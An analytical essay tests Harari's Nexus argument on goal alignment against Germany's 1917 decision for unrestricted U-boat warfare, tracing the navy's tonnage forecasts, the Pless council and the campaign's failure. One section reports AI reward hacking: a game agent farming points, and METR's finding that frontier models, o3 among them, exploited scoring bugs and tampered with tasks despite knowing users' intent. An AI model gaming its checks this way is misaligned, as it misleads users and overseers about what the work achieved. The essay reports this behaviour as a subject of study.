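# Germany's 1917 submarine decision and the alignment argument in Harari's Nexus

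## Harari's argument about armies and AI, and the German decision it is tested on

On 1 February 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain. Inside a declared zone, its U-boats sank merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. This broke the customary cruiser rules, which required a warship to stop a merchant ship and make its crew safe before sinking it. Germany had moved toward such warfare twice before and retreated both times after American protests. During the first campaign, which began in February 1915, a U-boat sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing more than a hundred American passengers. Berlin suspended that campaign after the sinking of another liner, the *Arabic*, in August. A second attempt in the spring of 1916 ended when President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off relations over the torpedoing of the *Sussex*, a Channel ferry. In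 January 1917 the German leadership approved the unrestricted campaign despite this opposition, relying on the navy's promise that Britain would sue for peace within five months. The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and Germany lost the war the following year.

For some months in 1917, the U-boats sank ships at about the rate the German navy had promised, but the campaign failed in its purpose. This pattern is also familiar in artificial intelligence, where researchers call the difficulty of making an agent's working goals serve the purposes of those who set them the alignment problem. Yuval Noah Harari compares armies with AI systems in chapter 8 of *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to the present. His military cases there are Napoleon and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Testing the argument on the U-boats applies it to a case that does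 not appear in either of the sections that make it, "The Alignment Problem" and "The Paper-Clip Napoleon", in the first edition.

### The argument of chapter 8

Harari discusses social media before he turns to armies. YouTube gave its algorithms the goal of reaching one billion hours of viewing a day, and other platforms similarly pursued "user engagement". Engagement is a proxy, something measurable that people pursue in place of what they really want. Harari's worst case is Myanmar, where Facebook introduced a programme called Instant Articles in 2016 that paid news channels by clicks and views, regardless of whether the news was true. According to figures Harari cites, legitimate media owned six of the country's ten top websites on Facebook in 2015, two by 2017 and none by 2018.

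Harari bases his account of the alignment problem on cases like these. He argues that a computer with a specific goal puts all its power and ingenuity into reaching it. Because it works so differently from a human being, it is likely to use methods its overseers did not anticipate, and the consequences may be far from anything they wanted.

Harari thinks this problem is older than computers. He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and whose book *On War* was published posthumously in 1832–34. Harari reads its most famous line, that war is the continuation of policy by other means, as a rule about the order of decisions. A government first settles its political goal. Only then can the army choose a strategy that might achieve it, and junior officers derive their tactical goals from that strategy. For Clausewitz, Harari writes, "rationality means alignment",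 so a tactic is rational only if it serves some strategic goal, and a strategy only if it serves some political one.

He illustrates the rule with a hypothetical war in which the Mexican army could invade Belize, crush its forces and take the capital within days. On Clausewitz's principles, the ability to win is no reason to invade until the Mexican government can name the political goal that winning would achieve.

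Harari's real examples are commanders who won and were worse off for it. Napoleon abolished the Holy Roman Empire in 1806, merged many small German and Italian states into larger blocs, and spread the ideas of nationalism and popular sovereignty wherever his armies went. He expected this to strengthen his empire. According to Harari, it prepared the unification of Germany and of Italy, and after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 France faced two new national powers on its eastern border and never regained its old dominance. In Iraq, the Americans won the battles but got neither a friendly government nor a more favourable Middle East, and Iran gained the most. Harari concludes that Napoleon's and George W. Bush's short-term military goals were out of line with their countries' long-term geopolitical goals. He writes that "maximizing victory" is as shortsighted a goal as "maximizing user engagement".

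The rule applies even at the lowest ranks. Harari imagines an American company in Iraq that comes under heavy fire from a mosque. Its commander can retreat, storm the building or have a tank blow it up. The tank is the obvious military choice, since it uses the American advantage in firepower and spares the company's men. But it may be the worst choice politically, because film of an American tank destroying a mosque would turn Iraqis, and Muslims well beyond Iraq, against the occupation. Storming the mosque would also do political damage, because Iraqis would resent it and Americans would die. Given what the United States wanted from the war, the rational order might be to retreat and accept a small defeat.

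Harari attributes the difficulty armies have in giving such orders to bureaucracy. Earlier in the book, he describes bureaucracy as a way of dividing the world into drawers so that people can find things again. An official who works inside one drawer tends to pursue its goal regardless of the effects elsewhere. Someone whose job is to raise industrial output, for example, may poison a river because rivers belong to another department. A modern army works the same way, with a long distance between the captain in the field and the president who sets policy. This explanation fits the thesis of the whole book. In the prologue, Harari rejects the idea that flaws of individual psychology explain the abuse of power, arguing that power always comes from cooperation among large numbers of people. Applied to 1917, this would direct attention to offices and procedures rather than the temperament of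 an admiral or a Kaiser.

The examples do not all illustrate the same failure, though. On Harari's telling, Napoleon believed that redrawing the map would make his empire stronger, which was a bad forecast about effects that arrived half a century later. Nobody had set him a target, and it is hard to say what proxy he was chasing when he reorganised Germany. The officer outside the mosque fits Harari's argument much better, because he can do very well by a local measure of success while the harm falls on people several levels above him. Better information might have prevented Napoleon's mistake, but it would not necessarily prevent the officer's if his superiors went on judging him by the ground he takes and the men he brings back. The German decision could be either kind of failure, and its relevance to AI depends largely on which.

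### Why Harari expects computers to do worse

Harari gives three reasons for thinking that computers make the problem worse than armies ever did. The simplest is that a badly chosen goal does more harm in a more powerful machine. The harm would be trivial in a pocket calculator, but a machine that can outwit everyone could wipe out humanity. He illustrates this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine is told to make as many paper clips as possible and, without any malice, kills everyone in the course of doing so.

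His second reason is that computers find methods no human would foresee, and he gives a real example. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, was training a program to play many video games, including a boat race. "Win the race" was awkward to write in a form the program could use, so the researchers rewarded the points the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, hitting other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race. Its scores averaged about a fifth higher than those of human players. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the goal as written without doing what its makers wanted.

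Harari's third reason is that people often notice when an instruction has gone wrong and go back to ask what it meant, while computers are much less likely to do either. He argues that a human player who found the lagoon would have realised that going round in it did not count as winning, and that a human manager ordered to make paper clips would have realised that nobody wanted humanity destroyed to make them.

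That was certainly true of the boat program, which had no language and no idea of a race beyond the screen and the score. It is much less true of later systems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that models from several developers cheated on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. They exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up of the task instead of solving the actual problem. METR rejected the charitable explanation that the models had not understood what the user wanted, because they showed awareness that their behaviour went against the user's intentions and disavowed cheating as a strategy when asked. In other tests of this sort, OpenAI's o3 model often gamed the task even when instructed not to.

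The training probably has a lot to do with it. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach these models to reason, rewarding answers that score well. An answer that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring gets the same reward as an honest one, and the model gets no extra reward for knowing what the user meant.

A model's later admission is weak evidence of what guided it during the task, because it may recognise a cheat only once someone points to it. But even on a cautious reading, only part of Harari's third reason holds up. The claim that machines cannot tell when they have missed the point has aged badly, but the warning that nobody should count on them to stop and raise the matter still stands, and the newer evidence makes it rather more worrying.

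Harari contrasts the human official, who would notice that a target conflicts with its purpose, with the computer, which would not. But a model that can state what the user wants and still scores points by doing something else looks more like an official who knows what his office is for and works to the target anyway. For 1917, one therefore has to ask whether the German leaders failed to see the danger from America or saw it and went ahead.

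*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, objects that Harari retells the paper-clip story and ignores its critics, who point out that no one designs a product with a single goal and then releases it untested. This is a fair criticism of the story, but it offers little reassurance. Developers do test their models, and outside testers did catch the cheating, but OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, two months before METR's report.

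### The goal at the top of the chain

Harari's own objection to Clausewitz is more fundamental than any point about computers. If every goal is justified by a higher one, the chain must end at a goal with nothing above it to be aligned with. Clausewitz's theory can show that a tactic is irrational given a strategy, or a strategy given a policy, but it offers no rational way to choose the ultimate goal.

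Harari illustrates the point with goals that Napoleon, as a Frenchman of about 1800, might reasonably have had. He might have wanted to make France secure and dominant in Europe, build a multi-ethnic empire under his own family, win everlasting personal fame, save his soul, or spread the ideals of the French Revolution. Whether a campaign counts as a triumph or a disaster can depend on which of these goals it is judged by. Napoleon did about as well as anyone in history at winning fame. Harari argues that nothing in Clausewitz makes French dominance a more rational goal than the family's empire or the salvation of his soul, though many people who think of themselves as hard-headed would consider it the obvious choice.

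He then looks at how moral philosophers have tried to fill the gap. He argues that universal rules depend on first deciding who counts, and that local myths tend to shape that decision. Utilitarianism, which tells people to reduce suffering, avoids this problem, but nobody knows how to measure and add up suffering. His example is the Covid-19 lockdowns, which probably saved several million lives and made hundreds of millions of people miserable for months. He asks how many "misery points" a computer should allot to a month with three children in a two-bedroom apartment.

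The objection also limits what the U-boat case can prove. Anyone who calls the decision of January 1917 misaligned has to say what it should have been aligned with. A German who wanted the monarchy to survive the war and one who wanted to keep control of Belgium would have judged the same gamble differently, and Clausewitz's theory does not determine which of them was right. A partial solution is to ask whether the campaign served the purposes the leaders professed. This is narrower than a test of rationality in general, but historians can settle it from the documents of the time.

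### Harari's use of history, and Clausewitz before 1914

The historian Niall Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, notes that Harari began as a specialist in medieval military history, then dismisses the alarm about AI in *Nexus* as the product of "shallow scholarship". A reviewer in *Reason* objects more specifically that Harari blames the fall of the Roman Republic on inadequate information networks and leaves out the usual causes, such as thwarted land reform and political brinkmanship. The reviewer adds that strong communications helped to bring the republic down, because Julius Caesar, away fighting in Gaul for nine years, had his *Commentaries* rushed home to keep himself in the public mind.

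The passage on Napoleon is open to the same charge. France's population grew slowly in the nineteenth century while Germany's grew fast, and German industry grew faster still. Attributing France's decline to Napoleon's redrawing of borders gives a tidy example of misaligned victory, but it probably overstates the effect of those changes.

A harder problem for the 1917 case is that the officers who ran the First World War mostly did not understand Clausewitz as Harari does. Harari says the whole of *On War* can be read as a warning against victory for its own sake. Hew Strachan (2011), in *Clausewitz and the First World War*, found that soldiers before 1914 studied the book for its lessons on strategy and tactics, the subject of most of its pages. Clausewitz wrote remarkably little about how strategy relates to policy, nearly all of it in the first and last of his eight books. He defined strategy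 as the use of battle for the ends of the war, which leaves out the top link of Harari's chain, the use of war for the ends of policy.

The 1905 edition of *On War* shows what German officers took from the book. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the Prussian general staff, wrote its foreword and said nothing about war and policy. For him the principal lesson was that the overriding aim in war is to destroy the enemy's armed forces, which is very nearly the maxim that Harari thinks Clausewitz wrote to refute. Erich Ludendorff went further. From August 1916 he and Paul von Hindenburg headed the Supreme Command, the leadership of the German army. In 1922, looking back on the defeat, he proposed to reverse Clausewitz, so that all policy, foreign and domestic, "must serve the war". Ludendorff's critics made the primacy of policy the central lesson of *On War* largely after 1918, in the quarrel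 over who had lost the war.

Strachan's reading also complicates Harari's hierarchy, in which policy directs strategy and strategy directs tactics. Clausewitz thought the limits of war also had to shape policy, because policy does harm when it expects war to achieve something it cannot. In 1915 Paul Creuzinger, the editor of a new edition of Clausewitz, urged his countrymen to fit their political aims to the military means they had. Strachan argues that for a Germany stuck in the trenches, the logical conclusion was a negotiated peace.

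But Clausewitz also wrote that no one wins a major victory by simply waiting on events. Arthur Schurig, who signed the introduction to an abridged *On War* on the Somme in November 1916, drew on the book to argue that a war of exhaustion suited the richer side, Britain, so Germany had to defeat its enemy outright. Two months later, German leaders took a similar view that time was against them when they approved the U-boat campaign.

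The chain from policy to tactics can still be used to judge what they did, but they were not betraying a doctrine they had all learned as cadets.

The navy was, if anything, further than the army from Clausewitz as Harari presents him. In *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, Holger Herwig writes, "Few military leaders read Clausewitz; even fewer understood him," and his first example is Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. Clausewitz had used "absolute war" to mean a war waged without respite until the enemy gives in, a theoretical standard for measuring real wars. In 1888–89 Tirpitz, who later built the German battle fleet, took the term to mean victory in the first great naval battle. Tirpitz also opened the public debate on the U-boats, in an interview published on 22 December 1914. He told an American reporter that England wanted to starve Germany into submission and that Germany could play the same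 game.

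## How the German navy calculated victory, and how the decision was taken

In the two years between Tirpitz's interview and the decision of January 1917, the navy promised three times to defeat Britain with submarines. Early in 1915 Tirpitz and the chief of the Admiralty Staff, the navy's planning body, told the Kaiser that Britain would yield six weeks after the campaign began, even if the U-boats spared neutral ships. A year later the Admiralty Staff said it could win in six months if the restrictions were lifted. On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, who had taken over the Admiralty Staff in September 1915, promised to defeat Britain in five months. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, recalled the first two promises in his memoirs, which Gay reprints in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* alongside those of other men close to the decision.

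### The men behind the memorandum

According to Herwig, Holtzendorff gathered outside experts in a section of the Admiralty Staff called Department B1, and four of them wrote most of the memorandum: Richard Fuss, of a bank in Magdeburg; the Heidelberg economist Hermann Levy; and two grain merchants, Hermann Weil and Henry Newman. They took many of their figures from publications that anyone in London could buy, such as *The Times*, *The Economist*, Lloyd's Register and the *Corn Trade News*. Holtzendorff also recruited experts from banks, steelworks and chambers of agriculture, so German business seemed to support the case.

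A committee of the German parliament that investigated the decision after the war was much less impressed. In its 1920 report, also in Gay's collection, the committee complained that the Heidelberg professor was no great authority on world trade and that the navy had consulted no one from the shipping business. Most of the experts the navy did consult were already known supporters of the campaign.

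### From sunken ships to a British surrender

The Holtzendorff memorandum consisted of a printed paper of 37 folio pages and a letter to Hindenburg that summarised it. Holtzendorff began the letter, published in English as *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff* (1916), by saying that Germany had to force a decision before August 1917, or the war would exhaust everyone and end fatally for Germany. He wrote that France and Italy were holding out only with British help, and that Britain depended on the ships that brought its imports.

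Holtzendorff then estimated how much shipping supplied Britain, in tons, the measure of carrying capacity that both sides used to count their losses. Britain had about 20 million tons of merchant shipping. The British government had requisitioned at least 8.6 million tons for military purposes, half a million worked the coastal trade, a million was under repair and two million served Britain's allies. That left 8 million tons at most, and from port statistics for the summer of 1916 he estimated that only 6.75 million was actually supplying Britain. He added 900,000 tons belonging to Britain's allies and a little over 3 million tons of neutral shipping, for a total of 10.75 million tons.

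He expected an unrestricted campaign to sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and frighten away at least two fifths of the neutral ships. He expected a limited campaign, even one that allowed U-boats to sink armed merchant ships on sight, to sink 400,000 tons a month and cause no comparable panic.

| Over five months | Unrestricted campaign | Limited campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 3.0 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
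| Neutral ships frightened off | 1.2 million tons | none counted |
| Total loss | 4.2 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Share of 10.75 million tons | 39 per cent | 18.6 per cent |

Herwig gives a slightly different schedule of 600,000 tons a month for four months, then 500,000 a month as traffic thinned out. The letter doesn't include this drop, which would reduce the total to 4.1 million tons, or 38 per cent. Herwig may have taken it from the longer paper. A second English translation, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (1916), has British traffic falling to, rather than by, about 39 per cent. That must be a slip, because a few lines later Britain still has three fifths of its traffic.

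Much of the case depended on fear. The unrestricted campaign was supposed to remove 2.2 million tons more shipping than the limited one, and over half of that difference was ships that would be scared away rather than sunk. Sinkings would take months to add up, so the loss would be only 17 per cent after the first month, mostly from neutral ships staying in port. Holtzendorff therefore insisted that the campaign begin on the day Germany announced it, so that Britain would have no time to come to terms with the neutral governments.

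Holtzendorff then turned from shipping to wheat. The North American harvest of 1916 had been poor, and he thought the United States and Canada would have practically no wheat to spare from February. Britain would have to import wheat from Argentina, India and above all Australia, and the longer voyages would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. The memorandum put British consumption at 141,500 tons of wheat a week and allowed for only about twelve and a half weeks' supply.

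Other shortages would follow. Britain bought a third of its imported butter from Denmark and its margarine from Holland, and half its timber came from Scandinavia. Without Scandinavian pit props, miners could not dig coal, and without coal the steel and munitions works would slow down. Bread already cost more than twice its 1914 price. The planners expected further shortages to bring food riots and strikes, until the government had to ask for peace.

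The memorandum is vaguer about this last step than about ships and wheat. Holtzendorff thought that losing nearly a fifth of its shipping would disturb Britain badly, but that a government under David Lloyd George, the new prime minister, would fight on. He wrote that a loss of 39 per cent was more than the country could bear. Nothing in the memorandum shows how he knew that the breaking point lay between these two figures. The navy could count tonnage, and used it as a proxy for a decision by the British cabinet that nobody in Berlin knew how to predict.

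### What the plan took for granted

The conclusion held only if Britain failed to adapt, and the planners had reasons for thinking it would fail:

- Britain could not ration food. Holtzendorff thought it lacked the officials to run such a system and that its people lacked the discipline to put up with it. He had a better argument too, which was that Germany had cut its bread ration while people could still eat other things instead, and that Britain had missed that moment.
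- Convoys would not work. By Herwig's account, the memorandum dismissed the idea of merchant ships sailing in groups under escort. Bad weather and inexperienced captains would scatter them, the slowest ship would set the pace, and the ports would clog when they all arrived together. A convoy would also give a U-boat more to shoot at.
- Wheat had no substitute. Levy based this view on the work of a British royal commission that had studied the country's food supply in 1903–05, a decade before the war.

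The last assumption concerned the United States, to which Holtzendorff gave a whole part of his letter. He wrote that war with America was so serious that Germany should do everything to avoid it. But he did not think Germany should give up "the weapon which promises us victory" for fear of a break with America, and he recommended planning for the worst case.

He then considered what America could add to the Allied war effort. It could seize the German merchant ships lying in its ports, but their crews had plans to wreck them first. It could raise troops but would lack the ships to carry many of them. Its money could not take the place of ships. Once Britain had sued for peace, America was unlikely to fight on alone, because it had no means of hurting Germany and would want its trade back. He concluded that the campaign was worth a break with the United States and was the only means of winning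 the war.

The planners considered America carefully, but only for the months they expected the war to last. The parliamentary inquiry counted this among their worst mistakes. Nobody had asked how Germany would manage if Britain was still fighting after the summer and American help had time to arrive.

### The objections

Karl Helfferich, a financial expert who ran the Treasury and then the Interior Ministry, was the most persistent critic inside the government. In a secret memorandum of February 1916, which The Spectator (1917) described, he told the chancellor that the navy had not proved its case. He thought an unrestricted campaign would probably bring America into the war, and he feared this might do more harm to Germany than the U-boats could do to Britain.

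In October 1916 he argued again, before a committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, that Britain could manage even if the U-boats cut its civilian fleet from 12 million tons to 8 million. Before the war, he said, Germany had supplied itself and carried a good deal of other countries' trade with little more than 5 million. Britain could also take back some of the ships its army was using, and its people could go short as the Germans had.

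He also doubted that U-boats could keep an American army out of Europe. Troopships were much better protected than ordinary steamers, so the Allies had shipped some 400,000 men to Salonica in Greece and were supplying them there, even though U-boats operated all over the Mediterranean. This evidence that protected ships could get through came two months before the memorandum dismissed convoys.

Helfferich admitted in October that the bad harvest and the larger number of U-boats had improved the odds. But he argued that nobody could guarantee success, and that Germany would not recover if the gamble failed.

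His last attempt was a telegram, which he drafted the night before the council met. In it he addressed the weakest point in the memorandum, observing that no one could say what percentage of lost traffic would make Britain give up. He also used the wheat argument against the plan. A neutral America would sell Britain whatever it had to spare, but as an ally it might eat less in order to send more. If Americans cut their consumption by a tenth, they would free 1.7 million tons, about three months' supply for Britain. Even if the U-boats sank half of it, the campaign might leave Britain with more bread than before. Herwig calls this effort half-hearted, and he did ask only for a few weeks' delay, but his argument about American grain was probably the best that anyone made against the plan.

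In 1916 Bethmann objected that Germany had too few boats. Holtzendorff had told him that 35 would be ready on 1 March, and that 17 of them would go to four stations around Britain. Each fortnight, the boats on station were to fire 36 torpedoes and sink 25 ships of 4,000 tons each, or 200,000 tons a month, not counting sinkings in other waters or by mines. Bethmann did not believe that such a small force could close off Britain. He also thought the navy had allowed too little for the new ships Britain was building and the German ships it might acquire from neutral ports. The sociologist Max Weber made a similar argument in March 1916, when he lobbied members of parliament and the Foreign Office with a rebuttal of the navy's technical claims.

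According to Herwig, the navy's tables of ships, coal and food had set the terms of the debate, and even the navy's bitterest opponents argued on those terms. He overstates this a little, since Helfferich said a great deal about American steel, money and manpower, which the tables did not cover. But the observation explains why the opposition weakened. If opponents objected that there were too few U-boats, the navy could answer by building more, and by January 1917 it had. Bethmann admitted in his memoirs that the larger fleet and the poor harvest had made success more plausible.

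### The failed peace offer

The chancellor's political position had also weakened. At a first meeting on the U-boats in August 1916, the new Supreme Command of Hindenburg and Ludendorff had asked only for a delay, because Romania had just entered the war and Germany had no troops to spare if other neutrals followed. On 7 October the Centre Party, which held the balance in the Reichstag, declared that the chancellor should base his decision on the Supreme Command's, and that he could be sure of parliament's consent if the generals wanted ruthless submarine warfare. In practice, he could no longer refuse them and expect parliament to support him.

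Bethmann's best hope was to open peace talks before they asked. On 12 December, six days after the fall of Bucharest, Germany and its allies offered to negotiate. He later told the inquiry that a promising reply would have let him block the U-boat decision. The offer named no terms, but Germany had harsh ones in mind, including guarantees from Belgium or, if Belgium refused, the annexation of Liège.

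Since the autumn, Berlin had been encouraging President Wilson to mediate. On 21 December he sent his own note asking both sides to state their aims. Germany answered by proposing a conference and again left out its terms. At the end of the month the Allies rejected the German offer as insincere.

This refusal left Bethmann with no alternative to propose to the Kaiser. It also released Ludendorff from his agreement not to press for the campaign while the peace offer was pending. Even before the formal reply came, Hindenburg had wired Bethmann that the military situation did not allow negotiations to delay measures the army thought right.

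It is less certain that peace talks had become impossible. Most members of the inquiry thought Germany could still have used Wilson's note to start them, while a dissenting member accused his colleagues of picking the facts that suited them. The leadership made its decision on 9 January without waiting for the Allies' answer to Wilson, which was delivered the next day.

### The council at Pless

Army and navy leaders met on 8 January without the chancellor. They agreed to demand the campaign and to seek his replacement if he refused to support it. Hindenburg said that he expected war with America and had prepared for it. According to an editor's note to Holtzendorff's letter, he then added, "The situation cannot get any worse."

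Bethmann reached headquarters at Pless, a castle in Silesia, the next morning. Admiral Georg von Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, told him that Wilhelm had already come round to the campaign. Bethmann then argued with Hindenburg and Ludendorff for about an hour. They expected the Allies to attack in the spring with even greater force than on the Somme, and they would not take responsibility for the course of the war unless the U-boats began cutting off supplies by 1 February. They were willing to take responsibility for the military consequences of the campaign, including American intervention, which they did not expect to have much effect.

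The council met at six that evening. The Kaiser, Bethmann, Hindenburg, Ludendorff, Holtzendorff and Müller stood round a large table with Rudolf von Valentini and Moriz von Lyncker, the heads of the civil and military cabinets. Helfferich, who had criticized the navy's figures more thoroughly than anyone, was in Berlin and did not attend.

Holtzendorff repeated that his boats could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to give in. Hindenburg said that the army was ready for whatever followed and that the chances would never be better. Bethmann, the chancellor, rated American help higher than the generals did. He warned that America would enter the war and send Britain food, money, aircraft and a force of volunteers, but he did not mention a mass army.

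By his own account, Bethmann said he could no more prove the campaign would fail than the navy could prove it would succeed. Failure, he said, would mean the worst possible end to the war. But he had no prospect of peace talks to offer, and he could not advise the Kaiser to overrule his military advisers. Wilhelm, who had grown impatient with these scruples, quoted a newspaper article by an industrialist in favour of the campaign and gave his approval. The council had lasted about half an hour. Müller thought Bethmann had accepted the facts without really agreeing.

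Bethmann considered resigning but decided against it. In his memoirs he wrote that the Kaiser, the generals and most of the Reichstag were already against him, so resigning would only have alarmed Germany's allies and divided the public. He also believed that Germany's prospects were worsening, and the navy had said it could not guarantee success if the campaign started after 1 February. He was defending himself after a lost war, but the pressure he described was real. The next day, the Supreme Command asked the Kaiser to dismiss him.

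On 28 January a telegram from the German ambassador in Washington gave Chancellor Bethmann one more chance to reconsider. It reported that Wilson still hoped to arrange peace talks and wanted to know Germany's terms. Helfferich had never seen him so excited. Bethmann sent the terms but did not postpone the campaign, because the navy told him that the U-boats had already sailed and that it could not call them back. The parliamentary inquiry later doubted the navy's claim, but it also doubted that the claim had made a difference, since by then nobody in Germany had both the power and the will to stop the U-boats.

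## What the U-boats achieved and what they cost Germany

The German navy sank about as much shipping as it had promised. Herwig puts the average at 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 tons for the next two, against forecasts of 600,000 and 500,000. The monthly German and British figures in Abbatiello's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016) put the average for June and July higher, at over 600,000 tons.

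| 1917 | German figures (tons) | British figures (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 520,412 | 497,095 |
| March | 564,497 | 553,189 |
| April | 860,334 | 867,834 |
| May | 616,316 | 589,603 |
| June | 696,725 | 674,458 |
| July | 555,514 | 545,021 |
| August | 472,372 | 509,142 |

By either side's figures, the U-boats sank about 3.2 million tons in the five months to the end of June, slightly more than the 3 million Holtzendorff had forecast. But the British government had still not asked for peace by August.

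### Why Britain could absorb the losses

Holtzendorff had counted on fear to keep another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping away from Britain. According to Herwig, neutral ships kept crossing the Atlantic, and Britain requisitioned some of them. Soon after the campaign began, Germany itself had to sign agreements that let Denmark, the Netherlands and the other northern neutrals continue to sell Britain food and timber. British mines never closed for lack of pit props, partly because the government put off building houses and sent the wood to the mines.

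Total tonnage was also a poor guide to how much food Britain would have. Herwig points out that four ships could carry the 15,000 tons of grain Britain needed each day. Even on the memorandum's higher estimate of 141,500 tons of wheat a week, five or six ships a day would have been enough. Britain could therefore lose a great deal of shipping and still feed itself, as long as it gave grain priority and cut back on other cargoes.

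*Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) describes how Britain cut its imports from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917, a saving of nearly 600,000 tons a month. Britain invested less in new buildings, which reduced its need for bulky timber and steel. It also bought more from the United States and Canada and less from distant suppliers such as Australia, so each ship could make more voyages a year.

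Holtzendorff had expected the wheat trade to need longer voyages, but it needed shorter ones. Herwig says the planners made this mistake because they treated the poor American harvest of 1916 as normal. That harvest was 640 million bushels, while the previous three had averaged about 900 million. The planners also overlooked the grain left over from 1915, of which 55.9 million bushels remained in July 1917.

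Wheat had substitutes too. Bakers mixed other flours with wheat flour to make "war bread", which saved about thirteen weeks' consumption of wheat flour in 1917–18, roughly as much as the entire supply estimated for Britain in the memorandum.

Some of the best-known British measures came too late to explain why the five-month forecast failed. The government asked people to ration themselves in February 1917 and approved a sugar rationing scheme in June, but national rationing began only in July 1918. Farmers ploughed up about a million acres of grassland in 1917 and a similar area the next year. The main benefit came with the 1918 harvest, when Britain grew a million tons more wheat and 2.6 million tons more potatoes than in peacetime. Broadberry and Vonyó find that average food consumption stayed above 3,300 calories a day per man throughout the war, after adjusting for differences in age,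 sex and work.

Convoys also took time to set up. Britain adopted them for inbound shipping in late April, but they were not fully under way until the summer. In the open Atlantic, a convoy was about as hard for a U-boat to spot as a single ship, so grouping ships left most of the ocean empty. A U-boat that found a convoy then had to face its escorts. Between May 1917 and November 1918, 16,693 ships sailed in ocean convoys, and U-boats torpedoed about a hundred of them (0.61 per cent) while they were in convoy. Herwig's figures of 393 losses among 95,000 ships, which probably include shorter routes, give a similarly low rate.

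The port congestion Holtzendorff had predicted did not happen either. Regular arrivals made it easier to plan the use of docks and railways, and the army-style Transport Workers' Battalions supplied extra labour. Like Holtzendorff, the British Admiralty doubted that convoys would work, and the prime minister, Lloyd George, had to push it into trying them.

World shipping losses from all causes peaked at 881,000 tons in April and fell below 300,000 tons a month by September. They stayed around that level for the rest of the war.

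### How close Britain came to defeat

In April 1917, British naval leaders thought they were losing. The American Rear Admiral William Sims recalled in 1920 that Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had told him the Germans would win "unless we can stop these losses - and stop them soon". When Sims asked for a solution, Jellicoe said he could see none. On 27 April Jellicoe wrote to the navy minister, Edward Carson, that British policy was "heading straight for disaster".

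Historians disagree about how close Britain came to disaster. Abbatiello writes that the campaign came close to choking the British economy. Herwig is more sceptical, and notes that working-class families ate as much beef, bread, flour and milk in 1917–18 as before the war. No major food riots broke out, and wages rose along with prices.

These judgements are easier to reconcile if Britain's condition in April is separated from what might have happened later. At April's rate, U-boats would have sunk over 10 million tons in a year, equal to half the British merchant fleet, although many of the ships were not British. Jellicoe had good reason to fear losses on that scale. But like Holtzendorff, he inferred defeat from shipping losses, and the evidence on food makes it unlikely that Britain was within weeks of surrender.

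Herwig blames the German failure largely on a shortage of submarines. In 1914 a German naval officer had estimated that a blockade of Britain would need at least 222 U-boats. Germany began the campaign with 111, and so many were under repair or in transit that only about 32 were on patrol around Britain at any one time. The navy had ordered no new boats for eight months in 1915–16. More boats would have sunk more ships, but the existing fleet sank as much as Holtzendorff had said would be enough, so its small size does not explain why he was wrong about the British response. The U-boat service lost 199 boats and 5,249 men at sea during the war, half its total force.

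### How the United States entered the war

Germany announced the campaign to Washington on 31 January 1917, and Wilson broke off diplomatic relations on 3 February. He did not yet ask for war, because he wanted to see whether Germany would carry out its threat against American ships.

In January, Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, had also sent a secret telegram offering Mexico an alliance if the United States went to war with Germany. Mexico would get back territory in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Germany sent the message through the American embassy in Berlin, as the historian Adam Tooze describes in a centenary essay for *Prospect*. British intelligence intercepted and decoded it, then passed it to the US government. American newspapers published it on 1 March, and Zimmermann soon admitted it was genuine.

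In mid-March, U-boats sank three American ships, the *Vigilancia*, the *City of Memphis* and the *Illinois*, within a few days. President Wilson's cabinet favoured war when it met on 20 March, and on 2 April Wilson asked Congress to declare it. The Senate voted in favour by 82 to 6 on 4 April, and the House by 373 to 50 on 6 April.

Tooze writes that the U-boat campaign, "compounded by" the telegram, left Wilson with no politically defensible alternative to war. Norman Friedman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, also attributes American entry to the two together. The order of events suggests the submarines mattered more. Wilson broke off relations before he heard of the telegram, and he did not ask for war when the newspapers published it. His cabinet reached its decision almost three weeks later, just after the sinkings.

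The telegram and the fall of the tsar in March probably both made it easier to win over the American public. With the tsar gone, Wilson could present the war as one of democracies against autocracy. But Zimmermann made his offer because German leaders expected the U-boats to bring America into the war. Even if historians gave the telegram more of the blame, it would still be part of the harm that the decision at Pless did to Germany.

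### American soldiers, ships and money

Holtzendorff was right that the American army would arrive slowly. Only about 225,000 American soldiers had reached France by the end of 1917, and Gay writes that the army did not become a major factor on the Western Front until about a year after the declaration of war. But by the summer of 1918, half a million Americans were in the front lines and 10,000 more were arriving each day.

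America also found the ships to carry its troops to France. Almost half of the 962,000 soldiers whom the US Navy escorted there travelled in eighteen large German ships that the American government had seized in its ports, despite the crews' plans to wreck them.

The prospect of this army also forced Germany to hurry. In the spring of 1918, its generals launched a major offensive to win before the Americans arrived in strength. The offensive failed and used up many of Germany's best troops.

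Help came sooner at sea, where the US Navy sent destroyers to escort convoys shortly after the declaration of war. American shipyards also built many cargo ships, and by May 1918 new ships more than replaced the Allies' monthly losses.

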